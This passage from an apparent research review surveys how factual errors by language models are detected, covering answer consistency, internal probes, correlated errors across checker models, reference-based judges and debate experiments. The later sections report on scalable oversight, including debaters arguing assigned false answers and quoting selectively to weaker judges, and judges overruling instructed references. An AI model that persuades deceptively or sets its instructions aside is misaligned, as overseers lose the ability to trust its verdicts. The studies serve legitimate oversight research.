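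Wrong answers to the same question matched each other more often when models reasoned, in all ten comparisons. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is mainly that they all go in the same direction. Models also make fewer errors when they reason, so the two modes failed on different sets of problems. When Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes had produced at least two wrong answers, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

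None of the five benchmarks tests recall of isolated facts. Three are purely mathematical. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro require factual knowledge, but they mix it with reasoning and list the correct answer among the options. With four options, even two wrong answers picked at random match a third of the time. Reasoning may have the same effect on names and dates, but this study didn't test that.

The practical drawback is also smaller than the table suggests. On average, fewer than half the answers were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. Agreement became a slightly worse guide to correctness. Its AUROC on the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger. A user of the reasoning mode therefore sees fewer errors, but repeated answers are more likely to agree on each one.

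Althoubi also summarises Kaihua Ding's audit of GPT-4.1. The model was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from students' runs that did not record the exact model version.

### Correct answers that vary

Comparing answers can also cast doubt on a correct one. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a question about US senators that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature 0. At a higher temperature it gave several wrong answers, so a self-consistency check would have flagged the original, correct answer.

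Such variation is common. When LLaDA answered the same TriviaQA question repeatedly, 41% of pairs of answers disagreed if it was never right, and 24% disagreed if it was right at least once. A cut-off strict enough to flag most errors that vary between answers will therefore also flag many correct answers.

Sometimes the method fails because it groups answers wrongly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service with "1998" on one try and "1 October 1998" on others. Both are right, but the full date entails the year and not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. The same can happen with any question that has several correct answers, such as a request to name a city in Kazakhstan.

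Whether a flag on a correct answer counts as a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Astana", on five tries out of ten. The flag is a mistake if the user wants to know whether this answer is true, but not if they want to know whether the model is reliable on the question, since it would probably give a different answer next time.

### Asking in other words

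A model may repeat an error only because of the question's wording. In an example from *SAC3*, a model said on every try that 3691 is not prime, and twice gave 7 and 13 as factors. But when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are one and itself, it correctly said yes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore have a model reword the question several times, discard any version whose meaning has changed, and compare the answers. They have to compare each answer together with its question, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. They can also put the questions to a second model. On two sets of open questions, their approach reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, 14 and 7 percentage points higher than repeating the original question.

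Rewording a question can expose errors that depend on its phrasing, but not errors that the model makes with every phrasing. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how common each kind is. They gave 16 models equivalent versions of multiple-choice prompts, made, for example, by shuffling the answer options. Individual answers changed between versions, though overall accuracy barely did. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time with every prompt, yet it changed its answer to 61% of the questions.

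Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT but changed only 31% of its answers. A check that varies the prompt would therefore catch far fewer of its errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same whatever the prompt. The comparison between datasets is rough because the researchers shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT but only the order of the worked examples for TruthfulQA.

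Varying the prompt would also flag many correct answers. Models were right on about 25–30% of the questions in these two datasets, but consistently right on only 15–20%. Some of the inconsistent correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, which a careful user would want to know about.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested what four simple detectors respond to, including one modelled on SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and then those of stable and unstable answers. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and dataset, but the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only 6. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors separated stable from unstable answers, but none separated right from wrong.

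The models were older, and a test of averages may miss some of what a detector can do. But the result is what we would expect from the entropy formula, because comparing answers measures a model's uncertainty, not the truth of what it says. Disagreement among the answers gives a user good reason to look the fact up, but if a model answers "Almaty" ten times, the agreement shows only that its training left it with a strong preference for that answer.

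## Reading correctness from the model's internal states

Even when a model answers "Almaty" every time, its internal calculations may contain a sign that it is guessing, or even a trace of "Astana". Probes look for such signs, and Tan and colleagues used them to catch repeated errors. Building a probe requires access to these calculations, so most research uses open-weight models.

### How to build a probe

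At each of its layers, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which researchers call the *hidden state*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical recipe:

1. Collect questions with known answers. Pair each question with one right answer and one wrong answer, preferably a wrong answer that the model gave itself.
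2. Run each question and answer through the model, and record the last token's hidden state at every layer.
3. For each layer, fit the weights by logistic regression, so that right answers get high probabilities and wrong answers get low ones.
4. Keep the layer whose probe works best on a second set of questions.
5. Test that probe on a third set, which played no part in the earlier steps.

A further test on a different dataset shows whether the probe has learned something general or only a peculiarity of its training questions.

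Somebody must already know which answers are right to label them in the first step, but using the finished probe doesn't require that knowledge. A probe trained on questions about other countries can classify the answer "Almaty" as right or wrong using only the model's hidden state.

The choice of wrong answers affects what the probe learns. If researchers invent them, the probe may learn only which answers the model assigns high probability. If every answer is the model's first attempt, most right answers come from questions that are easy for the model and most wrong ones from hard questions, so the probe may learn to recognise easy questions.

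### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *Inside-Out*, which tested whether models store more facts than their outputs reveal. They trained their probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, and sampled more answers to each question until they found a wrong one.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1, and another model marked the answers. If none of the answers was correct, the researchers added the true answer to the list of answers.

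They define knowledge of a fact as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

The scores can come from a probe on the model's hidden states or from its output, either as the probability of generating the answer or as P(True). A model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe ranks more pairs correctly than any output-based score does.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores.

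| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

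The probe ranks every pair correctly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 50%. A checker that accepted only answers above 50% would reject all six. K therefore measures how well a method ranks answers to one question, not whether it would correctly accept or reject a single answer.

The probe ranked more pairs correctly than every output-based score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage over the best of those scores was 40% (an increase from 50% to 70% of pairs, for example, would count as 40%). The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score throughout, so these models were also better at judging answers than at producing them.

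On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 tries about 95% of the time, so most of these true answers probably had a lower probability. The share drops to 7.2% when counting only the cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

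The probe's training may have inflated these figures. The right answers in its training data had to match the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which produces more unusual text. The probe may have partly learned what the dataset's answers look like, which would help it pick out a true answer that the researchers had added from the same dataset.

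### What choosing by probe gains

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose the best of each model's 1,000 answers. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random one of the 1,000 answers | 13.3% |
| The usual single answer, taking the likeliest token each time | 21.2% |
| The most common answer | 22.0% |
| The answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
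| The answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The highest probe score, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect choice among the 1,000 answers | 44.3% |

The probe improved on the usual answer by 2.5 percentage points (12% in relative terms), a small gain for 1,000 times as many answers. Simply choosing the most probable answer achieved almost half of that gain.

Adding the true answer would have gained another 8.3 points, but only someone who already knows the answer can add it. Hidden knowledge is therefore more useful for judging a user's suggestion than for improving the model's own answers. For example, a user who proposes "Volvo Buses" supplies a candidate answer that Gemma never produced.

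A larger gap between probe and output did not mean a larger gain. Gemma had the largest gap but improved by only 1 point, while Llama had the smallest and improved by 3.3. A probe can rank many more pairs correctly without putting the right answer first.

### Unexpressed knowledge or the wrong prompt?

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly and still fail to generate it. But all 1,000 attempts at each question used the same prompt, with no reasoning. The model might have generated the answer in a different context, as the WikiProfile results on question wording suggest.

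*Thinking to Recall* provides some evidence for this. In its experiments, which included the same four kinds of question, models that reasoned gave right answers that repeated sampling without reasoning had missed. The gain was largest for the weakest of the three models, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that it had more hidden knowledge. However, these were not the models from *Inside-Out*. A direct test would be to re-ask the 9% of questions on which the probe succeeded and the model failed, either with reasoning or with different wording.

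Ruscio and Thompson (2026) provide more direct evidence in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found 18 to 45 cases per model where the model answered a question correctly with one prompt format but not with another. When they copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, partway through the calculation, the correct first token became the top prediction in 56–89% of cases. Copying the state from a different question worked in at most 12%.

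In the same study, Ruscio and Thompson warn against assuming that the model knows an answer because it is readable. They counted a failure as readable if the right answer's first token scored higher inside the model than up to eight decoys taken from answers to similar questions. A trained probe could read 27–31% of failures, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. They also tried two other ways of reading the hidden states, and all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures.

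Next, they raised the internal support for the right first token to the level typical of successful answers. The models then began with that token in 83–93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31–38%. Failures that had been readable were no easier to repair than the rest.

The two explanations are compatible, because a fact can be stored in a form that only certain prompts bring out. In *Inside-Out*, the candidate answer also serves as such a prompt, because the probe reads the hidden state *after* the model has processed it. The name "Volvo Buses" may bring back facts about buses that the question alone did not. The result is strong evidence that models can recognise answers they don't produce, but it doesn't show that the answer was present internally before somebody proposed it.

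Sometimes the output already contains what the probe finds. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no" gave 0.89. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUROC was only 0.008.

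A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because moving it doesn't change how P(True) ranks the answers. The task also tested logic rather than memory. The risk of a bad cut-off is still a reason to compare any probe with the best use of the output, particularly since the probe in *Inside-Out* was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and P(True) used none.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states using a few dozen labelled examples often estimated real statistics, especially less common ones, better than the language model's text did. The labels may have contributed to this advantage, because they could teach the linear model to infer one statistic from related information about a region or company.

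### Truth, familiarity or confidence?

A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting something that only correlates with correctness, such as whether the model recognises the person or place in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals of this recognition in Gemma 2 models. One signal is active for names the model can recall facts about, such as "Michael Jordan", and another for names it can't, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Both work for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

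These signals also influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even refused a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. A model surely recognises Kazakhstan, so this signal would not help catch an error like "Almaty".

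Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, draws on the same association that would let it correctly answer where his political career began, whereas a model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland is only guessing.

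The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the model's access to the person's name while it answered. They classed an error as *associated* if blocking changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, and as *unassociated* otherwise. They then tested how well several detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

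| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject's Wikipedia article | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Some of the difference arises because the sorting selected associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers in one respect. The pattern still suggests that these probes mostly detect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, and are much worse at detecting whether that knowledge answers the question. Page views, which come from outside the model, detected guesses almost as well as the probes did.

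Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, so a probe would miss a larger share of errors on the subjects people probably ask about most. Training the model to decline to answer had the same weakness. After learning to refuse on unassociated errors, Llama refused on 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on correct answers.

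Other comparisons also find that hidden states add little to simpler signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to a detector based on the output raised AUROC by 0.03 and 0.06 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a second task where the output already worked very well. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. The paper argues that a model must represent whether it will refuse or invent an answer, because that is its own decision, but need not represent whether the answer is correct.

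This objection applies only partly to *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question. The subject's familiarity and the question's difficulty are the same for every candidate answer, so they can't explain why the right one scores higher. But the right answer could still score higher because it is more strongly associated with the subject.

### Does a probe work on other questions?

Evidence is mixed on whether probes trained on one dataset work on others. The probe in *No Answer Needed* (2025) predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. After training on TriviaQA, it worked on several other datasets but performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Such a probe runs before there is an answer to inspect, so it can only judge whether the model is likely to succeed.

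In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the patterns that separate right from wrong answers on science questions, school biology and common misconceptions. In two of three small models, the patterns had almost nothing in common. This fits their finding that a probe built for one type of question did not work on another. However, they estimated each pattern from only about fifty questions.

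Small changes to the text can also weaken the signal. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order, negated them or translated them into French and Spanish. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96, but the scores fell as the text became less like the model's training data. The researchers trained new probes on the altered text, so the drop can't be explained only by old probes failing to transfer. Scores for P(True), which asks the model directly whether a statement is true, fell even faster.

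### Flagging invented details in long answers

A probe can score every token while the model writes, so it can flag a doubtful name or date before the answer ends. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to do this for people, places, dates, citations and similar details. To get the training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail. In a test with planted errors, this labeling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

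On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model together with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. With the cut-off set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine details, this second probe caught 72% of the invented ones. If 20 of 100 details were invented, it would catch about 14 and wrongly flag 8.

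Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they made the model stop and decline to answer as soon as a token looked suspicious, they could meaningfully reduce errors on short questions only by losing about half of the correct answers. Newer designs may do better. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes outperform linear ones, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where a name begins and ends and another to detect whether the model invented it.

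Many false statements contain no invented details. "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" names a real country and a real city, but the relation between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues' labelling sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but they describe these errors as a central limitation of the method.

Their probes also worked on text from other models. When a model was given another model's answer, its probe's AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on text the model had written itself. Much of what these probes detect is therefore available to models other than the one that wrote the answer. Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, perhaps because larger models store more of the facts.

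## Using another model or a person as the checker

A model that has wrongly learned that Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan may accept that answer every time it checks it, but another model or a person may catch the error. A second checker helps if it has information the first lacks or makes its mistakes on different questions. If it accepts the same false answers as the first, its approval adds no evidence that an answer is true.

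### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false answers, and a user trusts an answer only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of false answers. The share is larger if their errors tend to coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))·√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

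Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false answers that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With both shares at 20%, the second term is ρ × 0.4 × 0.4, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the total from 4% to 12%.

| Correlation between errors | False answers both accept | Share of the first checker's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
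| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A second checker's accuracy can matter more than its independence from the first. If the first checker accepts 20% of false answers and the second accepts only 5%, then requiring both to accept an answer lets through at most 5% of false answers, however closely their errors match. At a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, about 3% would get through, compared with 4% for two independent checkers that each accept 20%.

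A second checker also discards more right answers. For every 1,000 questions, the hypothetical checker in the first section would pass 632 of Claude Fable 5.2's right answers and 24 of its wrong ones. Adding an independent checker of the same quality would leave about 506 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If the two checkers' mistakes correlated at 0.5 on both right and wrong answers, 569 right answers and 14 wrong ones would remain.

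### How often models make the same mistakes

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted many of the same false basketball scores and share prices, and larger comparisons also show shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models from five families whether claims from five datasets were true. On average, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. Much of this overlap came from a general tendency to answer "yes". When the researchers raised the threshold for "yes" so that each model gave that answer only as often as a probe trained on its activations, the overlap fell to 13.3%, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25.

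The probes did better, at 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28. Some of the datasets contain questions about a text given to the model, such as a film review, so these averages don't measure only memory for facts. On TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, two models both accepted 21.0% of false claims even with the stricter cut-off.

Choosing models from different families, a common precaution, hardly helped. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so someone choosing a second checker would learn more by testing the pair on questions with known answers than by checking who built the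 models.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no known answers. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. With the stricter cut-off, this exposed 30–78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. The test can't expose a false belief that both models hold consistently. If both believe Almaty is Kazakhstan's capital, they will accept that claim and reject its opposite, which looks the same as two correct verdicts.

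Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculates that *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ carry as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

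When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. But Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Those people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

Questions about Colombian law are closer to a test of stored facts. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

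At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. That is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer if both are accurate. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

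*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting probably inflates the correlation, since an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

The 9.6% overlap in repeated errors between a Llama and a Qwen model is consistent with these results because it comes from open questions, where a wrong answer can be any of many names. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong options, and a yes/no verdict can be wrong in only one way. The yes/no figures are the relevant ones for a checker, because a model that would never answer "Almaty" itself may still accept that answer from another model.

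### Judging with and without a reference answer

A checker that has a trusted reference answer doesn't need to know the fact. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference a reference answer makes. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, with full answers, and the researchers added 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200, producing 1,200 responses, and three people marked each response. Five of the models then acted as judges.

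In one test, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The researchers measured the judge's agreement with the human markers using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table also gives the approximate accuracy that each κ implies, ignoring ties.

| Judge | Reference answer | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
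|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 (89%) | 0.30 (65%) |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.86 (93%) | 0.16 (58%) |
| GPT-4o | Written by a person | 0.92 (96%) | 0.83 (92%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.65 (83%) | 0.21 (61%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Written by a person | 0.78 (89%) | 0.63 (82%) |

Without a reference, both judges were much worse at marking answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. These questions may also have been harder to mark, but that can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o did almost as well on them as on the others when it had a human-written reference.

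GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the business and finance questions correctly, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46.3%. Yet Qwen with a human reference could judge responses better than GPT-4o without one. This was clearest in a second test, in which judges marked one response at a time. Qwen with a reference had a κ of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the rest, while GPT-4o without a reference had 0.46 and 0.16. Many of the questions involve calculation as well as facts, so the benefit of a reference could differ for isolated facts.

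A reference must be correct to be useful, but a person doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, κ was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed as correct. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had altered to make them wrong. A wrong reference can therefore be worse than none. The mathematics and reasoning questions came with 40 answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of them were wrong or reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

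Judges without a reference tend to accept too much, a "yes" bias that appeared in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. Krumdick and colleagues found that this is worse when a judge marks its own responses. A human reference reduced both false acceptances and false rejections, and it made judges treat their own responses and other models' responses more alike.

Judges with an incomplete reference make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. A judge that sees only "Astana" and doesn't know the city was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022 will mark "Nur-Sultan" wrong. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in one widely used collection are factually correct. Three model judges that saw only the reference list denied correct answers 16–20% of the credit they deserved. A grader that also consulted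 Wikipedia when an answer didn't match the list denied them 8%.

People disagree too, even with good information. The human markers in the *No Free Labels* study had the reference answers and could look things up, but all three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of responses. The questions needed long answers, and a single mistake was enough for a whole response to be marked wrong. Feng and colleagues had two people look up the facts behind 400 short answers, and the two checkers disagreed on 44.

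### Judges that ignore the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with false ones. They told 13 judges to mark each candidate answer by whether it matched the reference, so a judge should have accepted a false answer that matched a false reference. Half of the candidate answers matched the reference they were judged against.

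On science questions, replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would score by rejecting everything. Judges mostly failed by rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. Reasoning also seems to help. On the science questions, Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% without reasoning, while a version that reasons fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. Larger models without reasoning were not consistently better than smaller ones, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem.

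Whether this is a fault depends on the judge's job. A judge that rejects a false reference breaks its instructions but is factually right. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges mark a response correctly because they overruled an altered reference. For fact-checking, the danger is that a judge will overrule a correct reference, such as "Astana", in favor of its own wrong answer, "Almaty".

In another test, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The judge was about equally accurate with either one. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges follow a reference when it agrees with their beliefs. But the original reference contradicted the judge's answer on these questions, and judges seem to have followed it just as well, perhaps because they are less sure of their beliefs when those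 beliefs are wrong. *No Free Labels* also found large gains from human references on questions that the judges had got wrong. A correct reference therefore seems useful even to a mistaken judge, although a judge that is very sure of its mistake could still ignore it.

### When the checker knows less than the model

Sometimes nobody has a reference answer, and the only available checker knows less than the model it checks. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the checker is no more accurate than the model, no correction for the checker's biases can more than halve the number of trusted labels needed to measure the model's accuracy. For example, if an estimate would take 1,000 expert-marked answers without the checker, experts would still have to mark at least 500 with it.

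A checker who doesn't know the fact can also ask the model about related details and look for contradictions. For example, a model might answer that Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan, then write, when asked about the city's history, that the government moved away in 1997. Even someone who knows nothing about Kazakhstan can see that these statements conflict. But consistent answers may still all be false, and a fact such as someone's birthday has few related details to ask about.

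Researchers have tested a related method called *consultancy*, in which they assign one model an answer, right or wrong, and the model argues for it to a judge. In some versions, the judge questions the model before deciding. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors.

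### Debates with a hidden source

Many debate experiments use questions about a long text. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a set-up in which both debaters read the text and argue for opposite answers, while the judge sees only the debate. The debaters can quote passages that the judge would not otherwise see.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no such extra information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

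Debate also helps less when the judge can read the text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the gain comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it.

### Debates from memory

Carro and colleagues tested debate on factual claims without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the statements differed on whether a supersonic aircraft that had an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

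Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy didn't help, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but the judges ended only about 8 points above chance. The accuracy of weighted group votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges improved less consistently. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human judges and more correct answers that a persuasive case for the false statement could overturn.

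*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more favourable results. After a debate, people were right about 70.1% of factual claims and GPT-4o about 69.8%. The paper also reports that debate worked better than consultancy for both people and models, but consultancy is a weak comparison because its single advocate may be arguing for the false answer.

### Arguments or quotations?

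Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic substantially improved the judge's verdicts, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no clear effect. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

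When a critic says a program is wrong, the critic can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input without being able to write the program. A critic who disputes an isolated fact has no similar test to give the judge. If the critic says that Kazakhstan's government left Almaty in 1997 and the other debater denies it, a judge who doesn't already know can only decide whom to believe.

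The statement may still help if it reminds the judge of something. A person who once read about the move may recognise it when the critic mentions it, even if they couldn't recall it unaided. The statement may also help by contradicting something the opponent has said. If neither happens, the judge has little basis for choosing between two equally fluent speakers.

The human judges' gains in the experiment by Carro and colleagues don't show that argument alone is enough. The debaters had no documents, but they were copies of a large model and could supply facts about supersonic flight that the judges had never heard. Each topic also had many connected facts, which make a false account harder to keep consistent. If the model had not learned the truth about a topic, neither copy could have supplied it. If a model has wrongly learned that Kazakhstan's capital is Almaty and two copies debate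 the question, the copy defending Astana may well have the weaker case.

A judge who can confirm that a quotation appears in a reliable source doesn't have to rely on the debater's word, but must still trust the source and the debater's choice of passage. A dishonest debater can quote selectively, and the opponent may contribute most by supplying the missing passage.

This suggests that quotations account for much of the gain in hidden-text debates on questions of isolated fact, but the experiments above don't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments, because they differ in their questions, judges and debaters as well as in access to a text. A direct test would give one group of judges the full debate, a second group only the quotations from it, and a third the arguments with the quotations removed. If the second group did as well as the first, the judges would have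 needed only the quotations.

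## Checking claims against retrieved documents

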